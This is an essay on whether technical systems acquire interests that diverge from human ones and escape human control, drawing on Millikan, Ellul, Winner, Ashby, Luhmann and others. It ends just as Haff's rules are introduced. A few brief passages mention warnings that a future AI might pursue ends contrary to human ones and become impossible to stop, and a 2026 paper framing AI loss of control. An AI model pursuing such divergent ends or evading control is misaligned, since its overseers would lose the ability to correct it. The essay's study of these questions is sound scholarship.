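# Whether technological systems develop interests that diverge from human interests

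## What it means for a technical system to have interests

For more than 150 years, writers have argued that machines, and the organisations and networks that grow up around them, end up serving their own growth rather than the people who made them. Philosophers, sociologists, biologists and AI researchers have all defended versions of this claim. Others think it is confused, or a convenient excuse for whoever is in charge.

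The dispute over whether technical systems have interests is partly about what counts as the system and partly about what "interest" means. A technical system consists of machines and the people, rules and organisations that keep them running. A railway, for example, includes the track and locomotives, but also the timetable, the signalling rules and the company that pays the drivers.

On a video site that recommends whatever keeps people watching, software ranks videos for each visitor by how many minutes that visitor will probably spend on them, starts the next one automatically and records what happens. The engineers periodically test two versions of the ranking on separate groups of visitors and keep the one that produces more viewing. Visitors naturally say that such a site "wants" them to stay, which raises the question of what would make that true.

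The claim that a video site has interests might mean that it has a *welfare interest*, so that things can go well or badly for it, as they can for a dog. Hardly anyone who complains about a video site means this.

It might mean that the site has a *goal*, an outcome that its behaviour keeps moving towards when conditions change. If visitors tire of cookery videos, the software shifts to something else and viewing time recovers. This definition is broad enough to include a thermostat. In 1943, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues proposed that goal-directed behaviour, in both animals and machines, was only "purpose controlled by feed-back", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996).

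Or it might mean that the site has a *selected tendency*, a trait that is present because it helped earlier versions to persist or spread, whether or not anyone wanted it. Suppose a version with a slight bias towards alarming videos wins a trial, though no engineer asked for that bias. The next trial starts from the winning version, and after fifty rounds the bias is strong because versions that had it kept surviving. Each round consists of counting results and copying the winner, and neither step requires that losing be bad *for* the software. So the site could have the selected tendency without having any welfare interest.

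A system can also have either a goal or a selected tendency without the other. An autoplay setting that engineers kept because it lengthened visits is a selected tendency, but it has no goal because it does not adjust its behaviour to reach an outcome. A new recommender written to maximise viewing already has a goal, though it has no selected tendencies because there were no earlier versions to select from.

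### Functions that come from a history

Philosophers of biology developed the idea behind selected tendencies to settle a different problem, how to distinguish what a trait is for from its other effects. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Pumping fits this definition because, unlike thumping, it explains why hearts are there.

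*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) bases a more careful version on copying. Very roughly, a thing has the function of doing something if it is a copy of earlier things that did it, and it exists partly because they did. A thing can also get a function from whatever produced it, if the producer does its own job by making such things. Philosophers call views like this selected-effects accounts. Millikan uses "function" in the same sense for organs, instincts, customs, words and tools, which is why the account matters for technology.

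Millikan's account explains how a thing can have a function it fails to perform. A can opener that won't open a can, however hard anyone forces it, is still a can opener, and a diseased heart still has the function of pumping. On Robert Cummins's rival account, a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the larger system, so a heart that can't pump lacks that function. Millikan also finds Cummins's account too broad, since it would give clouds the function of making rain in the water cycle, although clouds have no purpose.

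On Millikan's view, if an exact molecular double of a person formed by cosmic accident, its heart would have no function, because nothing about the double would be a copy of anything. She accepts this counterintuitive result "rather brazenly", on the ground that no such double has ever existed and that everything in the real world that looks that purposive also has the right history.

Other counterexamples are harder to dismiss because they don't need a cosmic accident. Mark Bedau describes a stick that floats down a river, brushes a rock and stays pinned there by the backwash the stick creates. The stick is there because it makes the backwash, and the backwash results from its being there. This fits Wright's formula, but nobody thinks the stick is there *in order to* make backwash. Millikan's copying requirement rules out the stick, but it doesn't obviously rule out Bedau's other example,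 the simple crystals that form clay, which can replicate and so undergo selection.

A feature's history can give it a function its designer never intended. An engineer at the video site might add a "more like this" button to help people find what they enjoy, and the button might survive ten years of redesigns because it lengthens visits. On Millikan's account, the button then plausibly has two functions, one derived from the engineer's intention and one from why it survived, and these can differ.

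### If a maple, why not a wheelbarrow?

Basl and Sandler have argued that anything with a selected tendency also has a welfare. In *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, Basl calls it a "central dogma" of environmental ethics that organisms have interests of their own, which deserve moral consideration, and artefacts do not. Basl and Sandler (2013) test this belief in *The good of non-sentient entities* using synthetic organisms, which are both organisms and artefacts.

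They begin by separating *having* an interest from *taking* an interest. A sugar maple cannot care about anything, but sunlight is good for it and acid rain is bad for it, even if nobody has ever heard of maples. Their explanation for this has three steps.

1. The parts of a maple have a history of selection. Earlier trees had such parts, and the parts spread because of what they did.
2. Anything whose parts have a history of that sort is a goal-directed system.
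3. Anything that is goal-directed has a good of its own, and its goals settle what that good consists in.

The argument that the maple has a good of its own also applies to a wheelbarrow. Its two handles are about three feet apart because people selected that arrangement for what it does, so step 1 holds. Steps 2 and 3 don't require the thing to be alive, so the wheelbarrow also has a good of its own, as do thermostats, cars and bombs.

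Basl and Sandler then consider several ways to block their own conclusion and find that each fails. Being alive could make the difference only if someone can say why, and the usual reason, that living things are organised towards ends, also applies to artefacts. Requiring a thing to respond to its surroundings and repair itself doesn't rule out artefacts either, since computers speed up their fans when they get hot and quarantine infected files. Natural origin doesn't seem necessary, because losing its nutrients seems bad even for a minimal bacterium made in a laboratory. The strongest objection is that an artefact's goals derive from its makers. Basl and Sandler answer with the example of a child whose parents deliberately disposed her, through genes and upbringing, to want to be a musician. The goal is still her own, even though her parents caused her to have it. Similarly, a broken leg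 is bad for the dog itself, even if people bred it to catch rats.

Basl and Sandler accept the result but deny that we have duties towards a thing just because it has a good of its own. Basl later imagined the last woman on Earth deciding whether to shut down her remaining machines, and judged that she has no obligation to keep them on. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, points out that this judgment doesn't settle whether the machines have interests that don't matter or have no interests at all.

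One could also reject the argument for both plants and artefacts. Which ancestors left copies is a fact about the past, and it is not clear how "this trait spread because it did F" could ever imply "doing F is good for the thing that has the trait". The clay crystals illustrate this problem. *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, a review of Basl's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains the consequence for anyone who wants to protect plants for their own sake. If Basl is right that plant welfare has no other available basis, rejecting this one means rejecting plant welfare altogether.

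Peter Singer and others reach much the same conclusion by requiring sentience, the capacity to suffer or enjoy. On this view, dogs have welfare interests, but maples and wheelbarrows do not. A video site has none either, unless something in it can feel.

The argument is weakest in moving from step 2 to step 3. "Goal-directed" in step 2 means only that the parts have a selection history; it does not even require behaviour that corrects itself. Concluding that something can be good *for* the wheelbarrow requires a further premise, and the intuition that supports this premise comes from cases like dogs and trees. The worry about technology can remain whether or not technical systems have interests, because viewers can lose sleep to a site even if nothing is good or bad for the site.

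### Talking about goals without settling minds

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a reason to continue saying that the site is trying to keep people watching, whatever we conclude about its welfare. His paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the term "intentional systems" for systems whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. This method is known as the intentional stance, and the online essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes its steps. The person making the prediction treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and then what it ought to desire, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it desires.

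This works well for the video site. If we treat it as "believing" that a certain visitor watches football late at night and as "desiring" minutes of viewing, we can predict tonight's recommendations without reading any code. In the definition reproduced in Coyne's *Intentional systems* (2023), Dennett does not claim that such systems *really* have beliefs and desires. Another passage, in Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), states more bluntly that some computers undeniably are intentional systems, whether or not any computer can be conscious.

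The stance cannot determine whose goal it is. Dennett tied the label to the strategies of whoever is predicting the behavior, and two strategies fit this site equally well. An observer can treat the site as an agent seeking viewing time, or treat the owners as agents seeking advertising money and the site as their tool. Both strategies predict the same recommendations on an ordinary day.

### Divergence, control and the owners

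A system with a goal of its own may be harmless. The problem is *divergence*, when what helps a system persist or reach its goal makes the people affected worse off by their own judgment. A viewer who meant to stop watching videos at eleven, stopped at two and regrets it the next morning is an example, but a viewer who spends four hours on chess videos and is glad of it is not, even if her brother disapproves. Divergence arises here because viewing time is a proxy measure, a quantity that the site optimises in place of what people want. Only measurement can show how often this happens on real platforms.

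*Human control* is people's ability to change, limit or stop a system without losses they can't bear. An off switch doesn't give people control if using it would cause such losses. The degree of control also varies from person to person. The viewer can leave the site but can't change the ranking, while the owner can change the ranking but may lose advertisers by doing so. A government can impose a rule on every site at once if it can pass one. A system can also be hard to control without diverging from human interests. No town can do without its electricity grid for long, but that dependence doesn't show that the grid works against the town.

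The main rival to the idea that a system has interests is the view that its apparent interests belong to its owners, or to other people who gain from it. On this view, "the site wants you to stay" is shorthand for "the shareholders want you to stay", because more viewing brings more advertising and therefore more profit. Moosavi, writing about plants, gives philosophical support for this view. She objects that Basl never asks who benefits when an end is met. Eyes are for seeing, which benefits the creature that has them. A car transports people, makes noise and pollutes the air, but only transport counts as its function, because only transport serves human ends. Without people, a car would still have these capacities, but none of them would be its function.

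The rival explanation, that the site's behaviour expresses its owners' interest, should be the starting assumption because it posits nothing new and identifies someone who could be held responsible. If it is right, the behaviour should change when that interest changes. For example, if the company moves from advertising to flat subscriptions, so that long visits cost it money, the site's tendency to favour long visits should fade. If the owners order the change and pay for it, but the old tendency keeps returning through the trials, their interest no longer explains what the site does.

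Competition makes it harder to judge whether a system serves its owners' interests. Suppose the owners of five rival sites would all prefer gentler recommendations, but each knows that the first to switch will lose its audience to the other four. Each owner pursues an interest by not switching, but none wants the result. It seems wrong to call that result the owners' interest, though a common rule might end it if they could agree on one.

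### What selection requires

The five sites raise the possibility that selection, rather than anyone's wishes, shapes what technical systems do. Natural selection requires that the members of a population vary, pass on their traits, and leave different numbers of copies because of those traits.

In a hypothetical group of 100 video channels, half illustrate their videos with a plain title and half with a startled face. Each month, new channels replace the old ones, with one newcomer imitating each plain channel and two imitating each startled one. The number of plain channels stays at 50, while the number with startled faces grows to 100 after one month, 200 after two and 400 after three. Startled faces go from half the channels to almost nine in ten without any newcomer choosing that outcome, since each chose only whom to imitate.

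The effect disappears if any condition is missing. If all the channels look alike, no look can spread at the expense of another. If newcomers pick a look by coin toss, the mix returns to about half and half every month. If the looks differ and newcomers copy them faithfully, but a startled face attracts no more imitators than a plain title, the shares change only by chance. The conditions don't involve welfare. They also don't require anything to be alive, which is why people can ask whether AI systems meet them.

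### What different kinds of evidence can show

A philosophical argument can show that a claim makes sense, or that it rests on a premise nobody has defended, as with the step from a wheelbarrow's history to what is good for it. It cannot show that any actual site has diverged from its owners' interests. Systems theory can describe how an organisation might keep itself going through changes of staff and purpose, but observation is needed to establish whether any organisation does. Mathematical models show what follows from their assumptions. For example, the startled faces took over because of an invented copying rate of two to one.

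Experiments with digital organisms or AI agents can go further and show an unrequested tendency arising, though in conditions the experimenter set up. Historical cases are the best evidence about control, since they record whether people refused or withdrew a technology and what they lost by doing so. Field studies can show whether people end up worse off by their own standards, but a harmful recommendation looks the same whether greed or selection produced it. Forecasts about AI have the same strengths and faults as the mechanism they extend. Proving that the video site is no longer under its owners' control would require a field measurement of the harm and a record of its owners trying and failing to change it.

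## Philosophical arguments that technology is out of human control

The evolutionary version of this argument dates back to Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter printed in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. The letter proposed that machines evolve as plants and animals do, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. People copy the designs that serve them best and abandon the rest, so watches might one day drive clocks to extinction.

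Butler predicted that machines would end up in charge because people kept giving them more power and more ability to regulate themselves. He expected people to eventually live under machines as dogs and horses live under people, treated kindly and probably better off than before. He still called for every machine to be destroyed immediately. If readers thought this was impossible, he argued, that proved their servitude had already begun.

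That last argument is about human control and has some force. But machines such as the electricity grid can be indispensable without working against people, and the letter even calls human and machine interests "inseparable".

Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) expands the letter into a treatise by a scholar in an imaginary country that has destroyed most of its machines. In *The Machines*, one of the chapters containing the treatise, the scholar answers the objection that machines can't evolve because they can't reproduce. He argues that red clover has a reproductive system even though it needs the humble bee to reproduce, because the bee is part of that system. People could likewise be part of the reproductive system of machines. No steam engine has built another, but specialised makers produce each of its parts, so he compares the engine to a city whose members all have different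 parents.

The comparison with bees and clover answers the objection about reproduction, but it doesn't show that people lose by the arrangement. Bees get nectar from clover, and a machine that people copy because it is useful to them presumably serves them. The scholar replies that machines "serve that they may rule", because anyone who neglects the newest machines falls behind competitors who use them, and may even die as a result. Competition explains how people could lose, but the pressure then comes from other people rather than from the machines, as when a weaver who would rather keep the hand loom has to compete with owners of power looms. Butler was also vague about what machines inherit, which modern evolutionary versions of his argument try to specify.

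It is uncertain how seriously Butler meant any of this. In a preface, he denied that he was mocking Darwin and described the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a book he declined to name. The novel also contains a rival treatise that describes machines as extra limbs people have made for themselves.

### Ellul's argument from efficiency

Butler's argument depends on machines that multiply, but Jacques Ellul, who taught the history and sociology of institutions at the University of Bordeaux, assumed only that people prefer methods that work better. His book *La Technique* (1954), translated as *The Technological Society*, is about *technique*, his term for all the methods that people have rationally worked out for efficiency, in every field of activity. Power looms and standardised school tests are both examples.

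People have always had techniques, but earlier societies used them in only a few areas of life, made little effort to perfect them and seldom borrowed them from elsewhere, as Heystee explains in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (2023). Custom governed most of the rest of life. This changed around 1800, when five conditions happened to coincide: long technical experience, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society flexible enough to reorganize and a clear intention to exploit technical possibilities. Ellul therefore believed that the modern situation was avoidable at first, but that people had since lost the power to direct it.

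His argument can be set out in six steps, using his own names for the characteristics of modern technique.

1. *Automatism.* Where people can measure which method is most efficient, they adopt it, so nobody really makes a choice.
2. *Self-augmentation.* Each successful method leads people to apply technique more widely, and it also creates problems that only further methods can solve. The growth continues whatever any individual decides.
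3. *Monism.* All these methods and their uses form a single whole, so a society can't keep the good parts and discard the bad.
4. *The linking of techniques.* Each method requires others. Productive machines required new ways of selling, then workers and consumers in cities, then town planning and mass entertainment to make city life tolerable.
5. *Universalism.* Technique has spread across the world and into every part of life, including the customs and beliefs that used to limit it.
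6. *Autonomy.* Therefore nothing outside technique, whether economic, political or moral, now determines which methods people adopt.

Ellul offers little separate proof of step 6 because he thinks it follows from the other steps. Most of the dispute is therefore about the first five.

### Efficient at what?

Ellul compares choosing between technical methods to seeing that four is greater than three. In his view, once the calculations are done, a manager who picks the better method is only recording the result.

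But calculating which design is most efficient requires a standard, and people often disagree about which one to use. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the history of the bicycle to make this point in a 1984 essay that helped to found the social construction of technology approach. In the 1870s, athletic young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and daring to ride. Many women and older men saw it as dangerous because it could throw them over the handlebars. When the air-filled tyre appeared, its makers offered it as a way to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists saw no need for it until riders using it began to win races. No bicycle was the most efficient until these groups had more or less agreed on what a bicycle was for.

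Ellul could reply that once people agreed to judge designs by speed, they automatically chose the faster one. This reply narrows automatism to the claim that people who share a measure of success will adopt whatever scores highest on it. That claim is empirical, and there would be strong evidence against it if many hospitals or armies knew of a method that was better by their own measure, could afford it and still did not adopt it for decades.

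Ellul's definitions can rule out such cases in advance. As Heystee presents his account, work is not technical to the extent that someone makes a meaningful choice in doing it. On this account, a driver who runs over a neighbour on purpose is not misusing a technique, because the act isn't a technique at all. If a hospital's refusal is also "not technical", no refusal could count against the premise. The premise would then be true by definition, and would be no evidence of how often people refuse.

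*From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff* (Hanks and Hanks, 2015) illustrates self-augmentation with power stations. Their emissions caused acid rain, and engineers and governments responded with smokestack scrubbers and emissions trading. The example shows inventions leading to more inventions, but Ellul also holds that the existing state of technique determines the next advance, and that wealth, education and politics are incidental.

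The history of computing doesn't fit Ellul's argument very well. Elwell's *Technique and Control* (2026), a sympathetic account of Ellul, concedes that he plays down the role of governments and firms. The Allied militaries' need for faster artillery calculations in the Second World War drove the development of the first large electronic computers, and the US Department of Defense later built the network that grew into the internet. Earlier techniques made these inventions possible, but funders decided, for their own reasons, which possibilities to pursue. Historians could test Ellul's premise by comparing countries that had the same scientific knowledge but different funders. If he is right, a change of funder should affect when an invention arrives much more than what people invent.

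### Whether the good comes apart from the bad

Ellul's main example of monism is nuclear energy. He maintained that physicists could not have developed the power station without first developing the bomb, because the bomb's technical problems came earlier. The actual order of events gives this claim less support. Enrico Fermi's team ran a reactor in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before anyone tested a bomb. Governments at war then used reactors to make plutonium for weapons before they built civilian power stations, but a government at peace might have chosen otherwise.

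The philosopher Andrew Feenberg makes the general case against monism. He argues that social conflicts shape a design, and that people later forget the conflicts and mistake their results for technical necessity. One of his examples is the boilers of American steamboats, which exploded for decades in the early nineteenth century and killed many passengers while owners resisted paying for safer ones. Congress imposed effective rules in 1852, and engineers eventually came to regard thicker walls and safety valves as part of a proper boiler. Passengers kept the steamboat and got rid of much of the danger, which should have been impossible on Ellul's view.

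A defender of Ellul might say that boiler codes and inspections are themselves techniques, so the system absorbed the protest and grew. That is true, but it defines "the system" so broadly that even a law that saves thousands of lives counts as more growth of the system, which is not how people worried about being scalded would see it.

The claim about linked techniques is easier to defend. Hanks and Hanks point out that once people live in scattered houses far from shops and work, some kinds of transport become rational and others, such as subways, do not. This can happen even if nobody prefers cars. A council that wanted to reverse it would have to move houses, shops and offices as well as lay track. Researchers could measure how much it costs to remove one method once others depend on it, and whether that cost rises over time. If it does, people gradually lose control even though they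 had a choice at each step.

Universalism is partly an observable fact, since ports and railways around the world follow similar standards. The cause is harder to establish, because trade, conquest and competition between states could each produce the same uniformity without any general drive towards efficiency. Ellul's argument also requires this uniformity to extend to the values that might have resisted it, and standard shipping containers are not evidence of that.

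### Does technique do anything?

Ellul regularly writes that technique "requires", "tolerates" or "judges". In 1962, he sent an essay in this style to a conference in Santa Barbara, California, sponsored by the editors of the *Encyclopædia Britannica*. Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and professor of English, agreed with much of it but objected that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster" (Matlack, *Confronting the Technological Society*, 2014). In other words, Ellul had described many human activities as if they were a single creature with a will.

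Heystee replies that Ellul didn't mean this literally. Technique exists only where people practise it or machines carry it out, and Heystee rewrites many of Ellul's sentences to have people as their subjects. This answers the charge that Ellul believed in a monster, but it also makes his conclusion harder to establish. "Technique tolerates no judgment from without" becomes something like "people who run factories and ministries ignore moral objections to efficient methods". We can then ask which people do this, how often, and what would happen to them if they listened. Some would lose their jobs or their customers. Others would only make a little less money, and it is hard to see why their conduct should be called autonomous technology.

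Heystee also applies the argument to artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group, warn that a future AI might pursue ends contrary to human ones and be impossible to stop. Heystee thinks they have overlooked that this is already true of a society organised around efficiency. But efficiency always serves some end, and that end can be a human one, as when a surgeon finds a quicker way to stop bleeding and patients ask for it. Showing that society as a whole is out of control would require evidence that efficient methods regularly make people worse off by their own judgment, and that people can't realistically give those methods up.

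### What happens to choice

Ellul accepted that people make decisions when they drive cars, build roads and print newspapers, but he denied that these decisions affect technology's overall direction. Hanks and Hanks illustrate both his view and that of the philosopher Herbert Marcuse with a shopper who can pick from fifty flavours of soda and forty breakfast cereals but has no say in how people work or what their cities are like. On this view, voting doesn't help much either, because few citizens have time to understand the technical questions on which policy depends, and those who investigate discover how much more there is to know.

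*Ellul and Technique*, a page of the International Jacques Ellul Society, argues that using a particular technique well matters little, because each technique has meaning only within the whole. Ethics would have to address the entire system at once. This argument depends completely on monism, the view that all techniques form a single whole. If passengers could make boilers safe without abolishing steam power, then particular choices do matter.

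The most familiar counterexample is environmental law. After Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, her 1962 book about pesticides, the United States created the Environmental Protection Agency and passed strict laws on air and water. Hanks and Hanks reply on Ellul's behalf that movements can change particular technologies, but only within a larger tendency that no group controls. They may be right, but their reply is compatible with any success reformers could have unless it includes a prediction, such as that total pollution will rise anyway or that governments will repeal the rules once they become expensive.

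Ellul also thought technique changes what people are able to want. Management separates the planning of work from its execution, so people on an assembly line need their bodies but hardly their minds. Entertainment then makes up for the dullness and strain, and advertising teaches them to want what the factories produce. Many workers say they are satisfied. According to Elwell, Ellul took this as evidence that they had gone numb, though Ellul allowed that it might not be true of everyone.

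He may have been right about some of them, since people do get used to bad conditions. But if complaints are evidence that technique harms workers, and contentment is evidence that it has harmed them too deeply for them to tell, then no survey could count against his claim. Any test for divergence has to give some weight to the workers' own testimony. Researchers could move some of the workers to jobs in which they plan their own tasks, and ask them after a year whether they would go back. If nearly all refused, their earlier satisfaction would look more like resignation.

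Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people and injured 23 with bombs in the United States between 1978 and 1995, drew on Ellul for his manifesto against industrial society. Ellul himself campaigned to protect part of the French coast from mass tourism, and Matlack finds "a message of freedom and hope" in his work as a whole.

### Winner's narrower claim

Langdon Winner, an American political scientist, kept much of Ellul's description of technology but made weaker claims about what drives it. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) argues that people accepted technological disruption as inevitable simply because nobody asked whether there were alternatives. This explanation is much less fatalistic than Ellul's, because people can start asking that question.

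His argument rests mainly on two ideas. The first is *technological drift*. People adopt each technology for some purpose, but the effects combine in ways that nobody predicted or intended, and society changes in ways it never chose. This can happen without the technology having goals or its owners conspiring. The second is *reverse adaptation*, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. For example, a school that adopted tests to find out whether pupils were becoming educated may come to define education as whatever the tests can measure.

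Winner's best-known worked example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which he discussed in a later essay, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that could harvest a row of tomatoes in a single pass. It handled the fruit roughly, so plant breeders developed tougher, less tasty varieties. Each machine cost more than $50,000 and suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although the harvest grew. By the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner thought that research, invention and profit had reinforced one another without anyone plotting the outcome, and that each step had seemed reasonable to the people who took it.

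The lost jobs and small farms look like drift, at least if the researchers were only trying to solve a harvesting problem. The tomato is a small example of reverse adaptation, since the standard for a good tomato shifted towards what the machine could pick. But the large growers did very well, so the harvester also served some people at the expense of others. None of this is a reason to think the harvester has interests of its own. People could also have changed the outcome fairly cheaply at the start, for instance if the university had spent part of the money on machines for small farms.

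The case also exposes a weakness in the social-construction approach. Pinch and Bijker explain a design through the groups that took part in defining it, and Winner later objected that this leaves out people who had no say. The harvester could have been designed differently, but its designers didn't need the agreement of farm workers, who had strong views about it.

The same rival explanation applies to larger systems. Hanks and Hanks illustrate reverse adaptation with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped what American nuclear power companies would owe after an accident. Ordinarily, those who cause damage have to pay for it, and an industry that can't afford the insurance doesn't get built. Congress changed that rule to suit the reactors. Hanks and Hanks describe a technology that people first developed to meet their needs and then pursued for its own sake. But the Act could equally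 be explained by companies wanting a subsidy and legislators wanting electricity.

To distinguish reverse adaptation from ordinary self-interest, researchers would need a record of people's aims before the technology arrived. If reverse adaptation is occurring, those aims should change afterwards, even among people who gain nothing from the change. If only the owners and their allies revise their aims, self-interest is enough to explain it. Some changes will also be improvements, because people learn what a technology is good for by using it. An organisation may also outlast its original aims for reasons that have little to do with machinery, a possibility that Niklas Luhmann's theory of self-maintaining systems addresses.

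### Kelly's more hopeful version

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, accepts that technology is autonomous. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), he calls all technology taken together the "technium" and compares it to "a very complex organism that often follows its own urges" (quoted in Matlack). He uses "wants" to mean long-run tendencies, such as those towards greater complexity and diversity, and doesn't suppose that the technium is conscious. He thinks these tendencies are good for people on balance because they multiply opportunities. Mozart, for example, needed the piano, and other children with comparable gifts must have died before anyone invented the instrument that would have suited them.

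Kelly and Ellul agree that technology gives people more options but disagree about whether those options amount to freedom. Counting the options can't settle that. A more informative test would be whether people can decline a technology and still work, travel and see a doctor. A smartphone adds to its owner's choices when it first appears, but it has become a requirement ten years later, when the bank has closed its branches and the car park takes payment only through an app.

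"Wants" is also too generous a word for a tendency. A river tends to reach the sea without trying to. If the technium aimed at greater complexity, development would reach it by another route whenever governments blocked one. Kelly's evidence for a built-in direction is that inventors often arrive at the same thing independently, as many did with the electric light bulb before Thomas Edison. This suggests that some inventions become very likely once earlier ones exist, as Ellul's self-augmentation also predicts. But the inventors of the light bulb all lived in societies where people would pay for better lighting, so shared demand could explain the coincidence as well as a built-in direction could. And even if someone was bound to invent the light bulb, that doesn't mean every town had to install it.

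## Systems theory and organisations that maintain themselves

The March of Dimes, an American charity, began in 1938 to defeat polio. A vaccine it had helped to fund came into general use in 1955, and in 1958 the charity turned to birth defects. Its leaders could have closed it, but they had experienced staff, many volunteers and a famous name, and they decided to carry on. Their wish to continue is enough to explain why the charity survived. Systems theory, the study of how parts interact to produce the behaviour of a whole, also covers organisations that keep going although none of their members is trying to preserve them.

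A branch railway can survive as a side effect of people pursuing other goals. Passengers buy tickets to get to work, and drivers turn up because the fares pay their wages. A regular service leads more people to buy houses near the stations, and they then need tickets too. This is a *feedback loop*, in which the effects of an action come back to influence it. The feedback is positive because each turn of the loop strengthens the next. The railway may also have negative feedback, which counteracts a change. If passenger numbers fall, the manager cuts off-peak fares to meet this year's target, and some passengers return.

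### How much a controller can control

Negative feedback works only if the controller has enough ways to respond. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made this precise in 1956 with his *law of requisite variety*, where "variety" means the number of states something can be in.

Suppose that without heating, the weather would leave an office between 0 and 8 degrees too cold. In whole degrees, that makes nine possible disturbances. The heater has three settings, which add 0, 3 or 6 degrees. If the thermostat always picks the highest setting that doesn't overheat the room, the office will be on target on some days and one or two degrees too cold on others. A cleverer thermostat could shift these three temperatures but couldn't reduce their number. In general,

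number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses,

provided that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. To keep the office at the same temperature every day, the heater would need nine settings.

Having enough responses is necessary for control but not sufficient. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues' *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes control as a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, so even a powerful heater fails if its thermostat measures the room only once a year. The paper also distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do. For example, a heater powerful enough for a blizzard is little help if its installer has set it never to run at full power.

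Under Ashby's law, no single passenger or employee can keep all of a national railway on course, because the railway can go wrong in far more ways than one person has responses. But the limit depends on what the controller is trying to achieve. The heater with three settings is good enough if the office staff are comfortable anywhere within two degrees. A government that wants trains to stop at red signals doesn't need a response to everything else a railway can do. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd with a dog, who can move a flock without directing each sheep.

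People can also widen their range of responses by organising. A ministry with 500 inspectors can deal with far more problems than a minister can alone, but the minister then has to control the ministry too. Chin and colleagues point out that the freedom that makes subordinates more capable also gives them more room to pursue their own aims. Inspectors who depend on the railway for their income may also hesitate to use their powers. If a levy on fares pays their salaries, for example, closing an unsafe line cuts their own budget.

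### Elster's demand for a mechanism

The railway's feedback loop explains why the line survives. Writers on society often leave out such a loop and explain a practice only by its benefit to the system. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster attacked this habit from the late 1970s onwards. He criticised, for example, the sociologist Lewis Coser's suggestion that conflict within bureaucracies stops them from becoming rigid. Even if conflict has this effect, officials may quarrel only because they want the same promotions, and they might quarrel just as much if quarrelling ruined the office.

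Elster set out five conditions for explaining a practice by its benefit to a group.

1. The practice produces the benefit.
2. The benefit is good for the group.
3. The people who carry on the practice don't intend the benefit.
4. The group doesn't recognise that the practice produces it.
5. The benefit keeps the practice going, through a chain of causes that passes through the group.

He thought that most such explanations never reached condition 5. Competition between firms can meet it. If bakeries that happen to keep extra flour make more money, they open more branches while others close, and the habit spreads even if no baker knows why it pays.

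The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that people can have good grounds for this kind of explanation before they know the mechanism. Naturalists before Darwin could reasonably believe that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Elster answered that a practice and its benefit may occur together because something else causes both. Cohen seems right that evidence can come before a mechanism, but the evidence has to show that the practice tends to appear where it would be beneficial. Showing this usually requires comparing many cases.

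### Systems that produce themselves

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word *autopoiesis*, or self-production, for what a living cell does. Chemical reactions inside the cell make its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that react. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars, while people from outside build and repair the factory.

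The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann extended this idea to society, and argued that social systems consist of communications, with human beings part of the systems' surroundings. Courts sort acts into legal and illegal, and each ruling draws on earlier rulings and becomes material for later ones. In the economy, a payment gives a baker money to pay a miller, who can then pay a farmer. Organisations, in his theory, consist of decisions. A decision to open a branch office requires decisions about its staff and budget, and these lead to more decisions the following year. An organisation can therefore generate work for itself long after its founders' purpose has gone, even if nobody there cares much about its survival.

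Varela doubted that autopoiesis applied outside biology. A cell makes its own membrane, but a payment doesn't make the next payment; a person does, such as a baker who needs flour. Luhmann could accept this and still be right that the economy doesn't depend on any particular baker. The loop he describes explains only why payments or rulings continue, and they would continue under very different taxes or laws. To explain a particular feature of the economy by its benefit to the system, he would need a further mechanism. The theory also doesn't imply that people are worse off, since a court that keeps producing rulings may be protecting tenants well.

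Luhmann did not count technology as a self-producing system. Lovasz (2023), in *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology*, explains that Luhmann saw ordinary tools as "trivial machines", which can't create themselves, and placed technology in society's environment, along with nature. Luhmann made a partial exception for "high technology", whose risks people discover only by using it. Dealing with those risks takes more technology, much as in Ellul's idea of self-augmentation.

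André Reichel argued in 2011 that technology does produce itself. In his account, it sorts things into those that work and those that fail, much as courts sort acts into legal and illegal. Engineers can only "irritate" this system or react to what is already happening in it. Lovasz largely agrees and draws on Ellul for support.

But whether a device works depends on what somebody wants from it, as the dispute over high-wheeled bicycles showed. A working pump also doesn't produce another pump, since someone has to order one. To meet Elster's condition 5, Reichel would need to show how working devices lead to further devices beyond what the choices of buyers and makers already explain. Luhmann's point about risk is more promising because people can trace the steps, as with the scrubbers that engineers added to power stations. Even there, someone had to decide that keeping the power stations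 was worth the trouble.

### Haff's six rules

Peter Haff, a physicist who became a professor of geology and engineering at Duke University, treats technology as a physical system. He uses the term *technosphere* for the worldwide network of large technologies, including the people, farms and governments that are part of it. In *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, Haff (2014) argues that the technosphere has largely independent dynamics, which he summarises in six rules.

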